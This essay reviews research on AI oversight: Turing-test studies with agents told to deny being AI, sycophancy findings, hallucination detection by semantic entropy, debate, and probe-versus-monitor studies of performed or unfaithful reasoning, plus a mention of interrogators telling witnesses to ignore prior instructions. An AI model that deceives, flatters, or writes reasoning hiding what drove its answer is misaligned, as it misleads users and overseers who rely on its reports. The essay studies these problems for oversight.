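In many studies of how people read AI text, participants judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind, in which groups of three chatted by text for ten minutes while working on a task, such as ranking items by their usefulness for winter survival. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents. The researchers had told the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial. The human participants were told that AI might be present only after the chat, when the researchers asked them to label each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

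The 786 participants called AI teammates AI 31.7% of the time, and called human teammates AI 27.6% of the time. The researchers summarised this with d′, a measure of how well people separate two categories. It converts both rates to positions on a normal distribution and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) ≈ −0.476 − (−0.593) ≈ 0.117

d′ is 0 when people can't tell the categories apart at all, and it would have been about 1 if participants had labeled 69% of the AI teammates and 31% of the human teammates as AI. The observed d′ of 0.117 was not reliably different from 0.

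But the conversations contained plenty of clues. A statistical model using features of the teammates' messages identified the AI in 95.3% of the groups with two humans and one agent, compared with a third for guessing. It did just as well without timing information.

When people explained why they thought someone was an AI, they tended to mention fast replies, repetition or a scripted feel. The researchers also compared the features that predicted people's judgements with those that predicted whether it was actually an AI.

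| Feature of a teammate's messages | How people's judgements leaned | What it indicated in groups with one AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast replies | AI | Nothing reliable |
| Conversational style | Human | AI |
| Few function words, such as "the" and "of" | Neither way | AI |
| Varied vocabulary | Neither way | AI |
| More positive tone | Neither way | AI |

People had the second cue backwards, since they took a chatty style as a sign of a human when the agents were chattier than the humans. Speed was a poor cue partly because the researchers set each agent to check the chat roughly every 25 seconds and reply only half the time, so it never answered with the speed that people associate with machines.

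The comparison with the statistical model isn't entirely fair to the participants. The model was trained on conversations in which the agents were labeled, and all the agents worked from similar instructions. The useful features might also change with a different AI system. The participants had a single chat, no examples to learn from and no warning that an AI could be present. Yan and colleagues note that people might judge differently if they had known this.

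An overseer can't tell whether a text is informative from whether a human or an AI wrote it. She usually knows already that she is reading a machine's output, and wants to know whether it depends on the file. Even a perfect AI detector would give the same label to a report from an agent that had opened the file and to one from an agent that hadn't. People also make merely fluent statements, for instance when they tick a box to confirm that they have read the terms and conditions. And a machine can write a dull, obviously artificial sentence, such as "Error on line 40," that depends entirely on the state of the code.

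## What does questioning a model reveal?

If an overseer can't tell from a report whether the system read the file, they can ask it questions, such as which line looked most doubtful. Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT went wrong because her question contained the material for the answer. A better question might be one that the system could answer correctly only if it had done the work.

Much of the evidence about how people question machines comes from Turing tests, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with an unseen "witness" and tries to tell whether it is human. Overseers don't need to make that judgment, but the tests also show whether people ask good questions and notice what the answers reveal.

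### Interrogators and readers

If asking the questions helps, interrogators should judge better than people who only read the conversation afterwards. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 psychology students transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The original interrogators had correctly identified 64.8% of the witnesses as human or AI, compared with 48.6% for the students.

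The interrogators had come from social media, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones drew both groups from the same student population and ran the two parts of the study over the same period. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interrogators did somewhat better than the readers with AI witnesses (60% against 53%) and slightly worse with human ones (71% against 73%). Much of the gap in the earlier study may therefore have come from differences between the participants.

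Even so, the readers had the answers to somebody else's questions. The experiment compares people who choose the questions with people who only see the results, and it doesn't measure how well either group would have done without any questioning.

More time doesn't seem to help much either. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI side by side and then choose which was human. Some of the models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers ran the test with a five-minute limit and later with a 15-minute limit, and the longer conversations had a median of 22 messages. The table covers only participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, because the longer test used no one else.

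| AI witness | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

A figure of 50% means interrogators could not tell the two witnesses apart. The extra ten minutes may have helped a little with Llama and ELIZA, but each percentage comes from at most 151 games, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Within the longer test, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

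### Which questions helped?

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", like telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. Few interrogators typed anything bizarre, though, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

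Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in a language with less training data. Each of 36 judges wrote questions, saw one answer to each from a person and one from the model, and explained each choice. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

The researchers sorted the 178 judgements made along the way by what the judge had relied on, and scored each group as follows:

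score = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + undecided)

Half the judges began with language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, but judgements based on it scored −0.35, so the judges would have done better by reversing them. In the paper's example, a judge cites a missing comma and a colloquial word like "gonna" to explain a choice. Judgements based on a witness's memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life scored 0.14. Those based on the known abilities and limits of language models scored 0.29, although there were only 24 of them and the advantage was not statistically reliable.

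The judges relied most on the feature that a model can most easily imitate. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent read a file could instead ask for a detail it couldn't get from her question or general knowledge, such as the third word on line 212, and check the answer in seconds. But if the agent still has access to the file, it can look up the word after she asks, so a correct answer would show only that it has read line 212 by then. To find out whether it had read the file when it wrote its report, she would have to remove its access before asking, or check the log.

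### Information that judges miss

Questioning a model helps only if the questioner can interpret its answers. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. Human judges had picked the right witness in 54.6% of them. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89.4% when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 77.9%.

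Giving the AI a persona caused much of the human error. Judges were right 68.5% of the time when the AI had no persona and 39.9% when it had one. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, while GPTZero was about as accurate with or without the persona. Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA every time, but GPTZero did so only 59% of the time, since ELIZA doesn't write like a language model.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much information the text contains and how much of it people use. They showed 3,824 people short stories involving elements such as deception or irony, each with one human and one AI response. Some participants had to pick out the AI's response and others the human's.

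| | GPT-4's responses | GPT-5's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a statistical model using features such as length and typing errors | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People's d′ when looking for the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People's d′ when looking for the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |

GPT-5's responses contained slightly less information about their origin than GPT-4's, but people's ability to use it fell much further. Length was the main clue to GPT-4's responses. GPT-5's were closer to human length, and people made only modest use of the remaining clues, such as dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. When GPT-5 judged the responses, its d′ was about 2 on both tasks, where 0 means no ability to tell human and model responses apart.

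These people couldn't ask questions, and they had difficulty reading the text. An overseer could have the same difficulty with an answer to her own question. If an answer about line 212 mentions a column that the file doesn't have, she will learn something only if she knows the columns or looks them up.

### Does the model ask anything back?

When people talk, both sides usually ask questions. If an overseer asks a colleague to check "the report" and there are two, the colleague will probably ask which one she means. That question is some evidence that he has looked at what is there. Linguists use the term *grounding* for the work of making sure both sides understand each other, which includes asking for clarification and repairing misunderstandings.

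In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took human conversations in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message. In one conversation, a student of English said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and remarked that it was a big responsibility. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement.

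The researchers also report that training on people's preferences reduces grounding, though the results for one model, from the French company Mistral, are more mixed. On the emotional support conversations, this training lowered the share of the model's messages with follow-up questions from 20% to 16%, but raised the share with acknowledgements from 12% to 19%. In all three categories, the moments the model chose matched a person's choices less closely after the training.

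A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined logs of people talking to OpenAI's models through two services. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. These longer answers may sometimes cover the right interpretation along with several wrong ones.

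The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and so did people playing the assistant in the comparison data. However, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and in 3% with a human assistant. This suggests that the models needed to ask more often than the human assistants did, although the tasks differed and a language model labelled the data, with some errors. Misunderstandings were also more likely after an earlier one. In one set of logs, users signalled a misunderstanding in 12% of their turns, and in 30% when their previous turn had also signalled one.

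The models in this second study produced too many acknowledgements, such as "I understand" or a restatement of the request, whereas GPT-3.5 had produced too few. The difference may come partly from how acknowledgements were counted, since the first study included only messages that did nothing else. A model that writes "I understand" and then misreads the request has produced a performed output. Asking the model to restate the task in its own words is only a slightly better test, because it can paraphrase the request without noticing that there are two reports. The overseer could instead ask what the model would do differently if she had meant the other report.

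Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may ask more questions. The later study also includes about 1,800 tasks on which a model sometimes needs to ask a question before answering. Most leading models in early 2025 did poorly on them.

### Approval that never varies

Overseers often ask a model for its opinion of their work. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user, whatever the merits of what she said. In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) argue that people learn social skills from reactions that vary with their behaviour. A teenager whose jokes always get a laugh doesn't find out which are funny. If a chatbot approves of every apology a user drafts, she can't learn from it which ones would work.

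The piece criticizes systems that approve whether or not approval is appropriate, though it doesn't object to warmth. It attributes this to RLHF, because raters prefer agreeable answers and nobody asks them to consider what would happen if the user followed the advice. It presents no data, and its claims about how such systems affect adolescents are predictions.

The basic argument doesn't depend on those predictions. If a model approves every plan, its approval carries no information, just like the output of a system that reports every file as clean. For its approval to be informative, the model must approve good plans more often than bad ones.

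The term "noncontingent" only partly describes such approval. Suppose one user says a contract is safe to sign, another says it isn't, and the model tells each of them that they are right. Its approval is constant, but its claim about the contract depends entirely on the user. An overseer who sees only one of these conversations might think the model had considered the user's argument and been persuaded.

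In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

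*SycEval* (2025) tested how versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond when a user disputes their answers to mathematical and medical questions. In 14.7% of cases a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, and in 43.5% it replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. The researchers call both kinds of revision sycophantic. That seems too harsh on the second kind, since correcting a mistake after an objection may be just what the user needs. All three models have successors, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The distinction between the two kinds of revision still matters to anyone who asks "Are you sure?" and sees the answer change.

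### Asking the same question again

An overseer can ask the same question several times in fresh conversations instead of challenging an answer. In the game of twenty questions described earlier, regenerating the chatbot's last answer could reveal that it had never settled on an object. Asking again can also expose an answer that the model made up on the spot, because it may make up a different one next time.

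It isn't enough to compare the wording, since "line 40" and "the fortieth line" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings:

1. They put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other.
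3. They estimate the probability of each group, either from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers or simply from the share of answers in the group.
4. They calculate the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings:

H = −Σ p(group) log₂ p(group)

Suppose an overseer asks ten times where the error in a file is. Seven answers say line 40 in various ways, two say line 14 and one says there is no error. The entropy is:

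H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

If all ten answers had given line 40, each worded differently, the entropy would have been 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would have given log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and made a stable answer look like a random guess.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69. The method doesn't require the correct answers, so it suits an overseer who doesn't have them.

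Measuring the entropy of a model's repeated answers is designed to catch confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that has learned a false claim from its training data may repeat it every time, and the entropy will be 0. If a model gets ten questions wrong but answers six of them consistently, repeated sampling can expose at most four of its mistakes.

High entropy can be harmless too. If the file has three errors and the overseer asks for one example, different runs may correctly name different lines. She should ask for all the errors, or at least ask a question with only one right answer.

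### Changing what should and shouldn't matter

A model can be responsive or consistent and still be useless. A sycophantic model responds to everything the user says, and a model that writes "no errors" about every file is perfectly consistent. An overseer wants a model that changes its answer when something relevant changes and otherwise keeps it. She can test for both behaviors with the same set of cases.

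Suppose she uses a model to decide whether to pay invoices. She takes 20 invoices and records the model's recommendation for each. Then she runs them again in fresh conversations, with one fact changed so that the right recommendation is reversed. For instance, the payment record now shows that the company has already paid. Finally, she runs the original invoices once more with the facts as they were, but adds that she disagrees with the recommendation. Here are the results for two models, along with two imaginary ones for comparison:

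| | Revised when a relevant fact changed | Revised when only the user's opinion changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Model B | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| A model that always gives the same answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| A model that answers by tossing a coin | About 10 of 20 | About 10 of 20 | About 0 |

If she had changed only the facts, A and B would have looked equally good. If she had changed only the opinion, the model that always gives the same answer would have looked better than B.

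Twenty cases are enough to distinguish A from B, but they leave A's score uncertain. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% range for A's difference is about −0.08 to 0.38, so the facts may have no more effect on A than her opinion does. B's range is roughly 0.7 to 1.

The test needs a third run, in which the overseer asks again with nothing changed, because this repeated sampling provides the baseline for the other two columns. Suppose model A revises 14 of its 20 recommendations in that run. Then the overseer's opinion accounts for hardly any of the 15 revisions, and A's main problem is instability. If A revises none of them, the 15 revisions are good evidence of sycophancy.

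She also has to be sure the opinion is irrelevant. If an experienced accountant says an invoice looks wrong, a sensible colleague would look again and might change his mind. She could avoid this by attributing the opinion to someone who hasn't seen the invoice. She should also check how each answer changed, because a model that switches from "pay" to "ask the supplier for a discount" has responded to the payment record without understanding it.

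With this test, the overseer doesn't have to judge how sincere an answer sounds, as she would in a conversation. But she needs cases where she already knows what should change the answer, and a model that passes on simple invoices may fail on complicated ones. Asking a model how confident it is, or what it was thinking, raises further problems because the answers are about the model's own states, which she can't change as she can an invoice.

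### Adding an opponent

Researchers have tried giving an overseer who doesn't know the answer a second model to argue against the first. *RogueAI* (2026) turns a related idea into a detective game in which the player questions two AI agents and has to work out which one has been instructed to deceive. This is closer to an overseer's task than a Turing test is, because the player knows both agents are AI and has to decide which one to believe.

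In experiments on debate, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help.

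In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with human debaters, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let judges question either two opposing experts or a single expert as the discussion went on. The single expert argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with two experts and 74% with one, so being able to question a lone expert didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. The study doesn't show how much the questions themselves helped. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately with two AI advisers debating than with a single adviser.

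An opponent can help an overseer who hasn't read the story. She doesn't know which question would expose a false claim about it, but an opponent who has read it can quote the passage that contradicts the claim. In Khan's experiment, the judges could also see whether a debater's quotations came from the story, so they didn't have to rely on the arguments alone. If neither debater had opened the file, an overseer might get two persuasive arguments about its contents, and choosing the better one wouldn't help her find the errors in it.

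## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

An overseer who can read a model's reasoning text may not need to question the model or find an opponent to argue against it. Suppose the text covers a file section by section, notes an odd total on line 40, attributes it to rounding, and ends with "no errors". The overseer will probably believe that the model doubted the total and that the rounding explanation settled the doubt.

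She could be wrong in two ways, and researchers have looked for both. The verdict may have come from something the text never mentions, such as a remark in her request that a senior colleague had already approved the file. Or the verdict of "no errors" may not have depended on what the model wrote about line 40, in which case the doubt it expressed there was performed.

### Hints that go unmentioned

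To check whether a model's written reasoning omits causes of its answer, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models can switch without mentioning the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 in reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning, as Dalton notes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026).

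Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning as after all of it, it didn't need the second half to reach that answer. According to Han, Kim and Jeon's summary of the results in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the model's size.

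A hint experiment tests only the cause that the researchers planted, and only when the model follows the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that the newest models rarely follow such hints, so these experiments produce fewer and fewer cases to judge. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

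### Reading the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for performed deliberation without using hints. They studied two large models whose activations anyone can inspect, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in each reasoning text, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

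1. A probe read the model's activations. Ordinary probes, which look at a single point in the text, were right only 32% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, where guessing would give about 25%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which parts of the text so far deserve weight and combines their activations. Averaged over all points in the texts, it was right 88% of the time.
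2. They cut the reasoning off and made the model choose a letter at once. They call this forced answering.
3. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and inferred which answer the first model was heading for. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. Researchers call such a reader a monitor.

Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap between the first two methods and the third. If the probe can already predict the answer and the monitor can't, the model has an answer available that its text has not revealed.

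One example is a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's initial prediction was the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer.

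To put a number on performativity, the researchers compared how quickly the methods became more accurate as the text went on. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a set of texts and the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The probe gains 0.2 and the monitor gains 0.8, so the difference is 0.6. Most of what the monitor learned from the text was already in the activations when the text began. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the difference is 0. (The researchers made this comparison for each twentieth of the text and averaged the results.)

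| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Both models' reasoning was much more performative on the easier MMLU questions than on the harder GPQA-Diamond ones. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's performativity score fell almost to zero, but GPT-OSS's was still about half its MMLU score. The researchers had trained the probes only on MMLU, but training them further on a few GPQA-Diamond questions barely changed their accuracy on that benchmark. Forced answering, which doesn't need a probe, showed the same pattern.

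These scores compare how fast the probe and the monitor improve, not how far apart they are. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 therefore means that the text and the activations became informative at about the same pace, though the probe was still somewhat ahead. Some gap on easy questions is unavoidable, because a model that remembers the answer may have it before writing the first sentence, when the monitor has nothing to read.

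The same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. An overseer therefore can't classify a model's reasoning as performed or genuine across all tasks, because that depends on how hard each task is for the model. Difficulty also matters when interpreting Levy and colleagues' finding that people barely beat chance at identifying which earlier sentence a step depended on, since their test used easy problems.

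### "Wait" and "aha"

Reasoning texts often contain moments when the model seems to change course, such as "Wait, that's wrong" or "I see now". Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. If these were just as common when the model was internally certain, they might well be purely performed.

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 per step in the high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the others.

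According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's beliefs shift a lot, but in these figures they were only about twice as common in the less confident responses. If all of DeepSeek-R1's responses had been equally long, about 24% of the moments would have come from responses in which the probe's beliefs stayed steady. A "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but far from conclusive.

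Written reconsideration is even weaker evidence of when the model changed its mind. The researchers found mixed results when they checked whether it clustered around sudden changes in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of such a change as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the change in confidence. The results also varied substantially with the number of steps and the size of change that the researchers chose to look for. An overseer who reads "Wait" in a model's reasoning therefore shouldn't assume that anything changed at that point.

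### Nine models, step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied timing in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They divided each reasoning text into steps and checked at each step whether the model had committed internally to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet.

To judge whether the model had committed to the correct answer at each step, they used the logit lens, a technique that converts activations inside the network into the word probabilities it would produce if it stopped there. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. Their main measure is the share of steps at which this result matches whether the text has stated the answer yet. For example, if a model commits at step 3 of a ten-step text and first writes the answer at step 8, the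 two disagree on steps 3 to 7, so the agreement is 50%.

Agreement averaged 61.9% and depended much more on the problems than on the model. It ranged from 4.4% on the ProsQA planning task, for Qwen2.5-32B, to 91.6% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge questions, for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", in which the text continues while the model's internal commitment hardly changes. They interpret this as the model writing plausible reasoning after it has already settled on an answer.

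Their measures allow other interpretations because both depend on the correct answer. A model firmly committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and the text counts as having reached an answer as soon as the correct one appears, even if only as one of several possibilities. Some mismatches could therefore be cases where the text names the right answer before the model favours it. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the model commits at least two steps before the text gives the answer, so it is unclear how many of these steps followed an early commitment at all.

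They got better evidence by changing the texts. When they replaced confabulated steps with other text, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps did more damage. Cutting a text off at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, but this result is harder to interpret. If confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves the model with more of its reasoning.

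One of Li and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, in which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on easy questions, where models needed it least. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task. But the rank correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance, and the result depended heavily on ProsQA. This evidence is too weak to overturn the link between easy questions and performed reasoning, but it suggests that the link may not hold for every kind of problem.

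### Has the model really decided?

Both studies infer from an early, readable answer that the model's final answer is already fixed. This inference calls for caution for several reasons.

Han and colleagues point out that a probe might be detecting the word the model is about to write. They gave models logic puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read from the activations only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion.

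In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. So the candidate a model is about to mention can have very little to do with its final answer.

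However, this doesn't explain away the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on questions of that kind with a probe like Boppana's, and the probe could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention. It could often do so before the text had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't simply solving the questions. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and the researchers can't say which of these differences reversed the result.

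Information can also be present in a model without determining what it does. Dalton studied how Olmo-3-7B, an open model, adds numbers of up to six digits. Probes could read from its activations whether a column required carrying a 1. He then replaced activations with those from a sum with the opposite carry, but in 64 pairs of sums, the model never gave the answer that the new carry should have produced. He may have replaced the wrong activations, but the result suggests that a model may not use everything a probe can read.

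Even if the early answer is the model's own best guess, it may not be final. A doctor may suspect flu within a minute and still order a test. If the test confirms flu, a good observer could have predicted the diagnosis before the test. The doctor still wasn't pretending, because a different result would have changed her mind. Checking a likely answer is for show only if no result could change the answer.

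Probes can't settle that by themselves. *Reasoning Theater*, a web version of the study from Goodfire, where most of its authors work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut 67.7% of the text on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the accuracy. So the last two thirds of the text added little accuracy on average. It may have corrected some answers, though the probe's own mistakes could also explain part of the loss. Goodfire adds that "performative" is not meant to imply deception, and that it may be rational for a model aiming only for accuracy to continue when it is already confident.

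Other researchers have counted how often models' checks change their answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of the reflections in eight models' reasoning left the answer unchanged, and that models reflected more on easier problems. The 90% figure alone doesn't show whether the models were really checking. If a model gets 92 of 100 first answers right, a perfect checker would confirm those 92 and correct the other eight, while one that approved every answer without checking would confirm all 100. Both would confirm more than 90%, so to distinguish them we need to know what happens to the wrong answers.

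*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined how DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after giving an answer. The model corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. The study also looked at 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or another model, QwQ, had failed to correct a wrong first answer, and found that getting the models to reflect more fully could help. This suggests the models could find some of these mistakes but usually didn't look for them properly.

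A verdict reached before the model writes any reasoning may still rest on evidence. If the model already has a file's contents, for example, its activations could reflect an error on line 40 from the start. The verdict would then depend on the file, even though the line-by-line search the model wrote out afterward played no part in reaching it. An overseer can test whether the verdict depends on the file by swapping the file, and whether it depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short.

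### When the model needs the text

When a model can't solve a problem immediately, it often uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 4% of the answers they eventually got right. Their accuracy was 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full text.

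The study also found that when these models read a finished reasoning text, they tended to take the answer from wherever it appeared instead of following the steps. Altering a finished text can therefore make a step look useless even if it mattered when the model wrote it, so Li's replacement test warrants some caution.

Dalton shows that one model's reasoning can help another. He took Olmo-3 at three stages of training and had each version answer from reasoning written by each of the others. All three were more accurate when given the fully trained version's reasoning. The versions were about equally good at using a given text, so the text itself had improved.

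### Explanations that predict behaviour

An overseer may care more about why a model reached its answer than when, because the reasons should help her predict how it will treat the next case. If a model's answer that a patient probably has heart disease changes when only the patient's age changes, a good explanation of the original answer would have mentioned age.

Mayne and colleagues turned this into a test. They gave a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. They then took a similar case that differed in at most two features, and had another language model predict what the first would answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

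gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

The gain was between 11% and 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning texts instead of the explanations written for users. This is direct evidence that such texts are not just decoration.

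It is less clear that the explanations worked by describing what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across all five model families, another model's explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own. The researchers reasonably take the remainder as evidence that models have some special access to their own decision-making. But most of the benefit came from information another model could also supply, perhaps because models tend to weigh such cases in similar ways.

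Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes.

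The predictors were language models, so people might gain more or less from the same explanations. The questions all had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. Within those limits, the results are compatible with the evidence of performed deliberation, because a reasoning text can misrepresent when a model settled on an answer but still correctly identify what the answer depended on. Similarly, a judge may know her verdict before she starts to write her opinion, and the opinion can still give the considerations that decided the case.

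### Is a reasoning model a cooperative speaker?
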